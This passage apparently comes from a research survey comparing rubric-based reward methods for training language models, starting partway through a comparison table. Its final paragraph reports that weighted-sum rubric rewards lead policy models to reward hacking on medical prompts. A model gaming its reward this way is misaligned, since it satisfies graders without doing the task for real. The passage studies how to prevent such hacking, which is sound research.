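|---|---|---|
| ProRubric | A language model groups and rewrites each rubric | The judge gives one verdict per group |
| Rubric Dropout | Nothing, or grouping similar criteria | No extra calls to the judge |
| Precision reward | Nothing | The judge splits each answer, matches sentences to criteria and checks facts |
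| Criteria added online | Nothing | A model compares answers and writes new criteria at each step |
| Dynalize | Someone trains a preference reward model | A large model looks for flaws every five steps, and a judge checks every answer |

Dropout is the easiest to try, since the judge already marks the whole rubric in one call. Asking for one overall score is also easy. The precision reward requires the most detailed judging, and part of that work is difficult for judges. The training judge's verdicts on whether a sentence is necessary had a correlation of only 0.53 with those of three stronger models.

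The main ProRubric results come from three runs at each of two policy sizes. In medicine, every ProRubric run with the smaller policy had higher appropriateness than every run with the weighted sum. *Rubric Dropout* has only one run per setting, so its differences of one or two points in medicine could be due to chance, although the pattern recurs across sizes and fields.

Combining changes sometimes helped. For example, adding a criterion or a mild KL penalty improved ProRubric. But the precision reward did much worse with criteria rewritten at each step than with fixed requirements for necessity and correctness, so methods that work separately may interfere with each other when combined.

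The studies of ProRubric, dropout and the precision reward all used medical prompts from the RubricHub collection, whose rubrics consist mostly of presence criteria. All three found that the weighted sum leads to hacking, but that shared finding is based partly on one set of rubrics. Their gains also can't be compared directly, because each study used its own judges and measure of quality.
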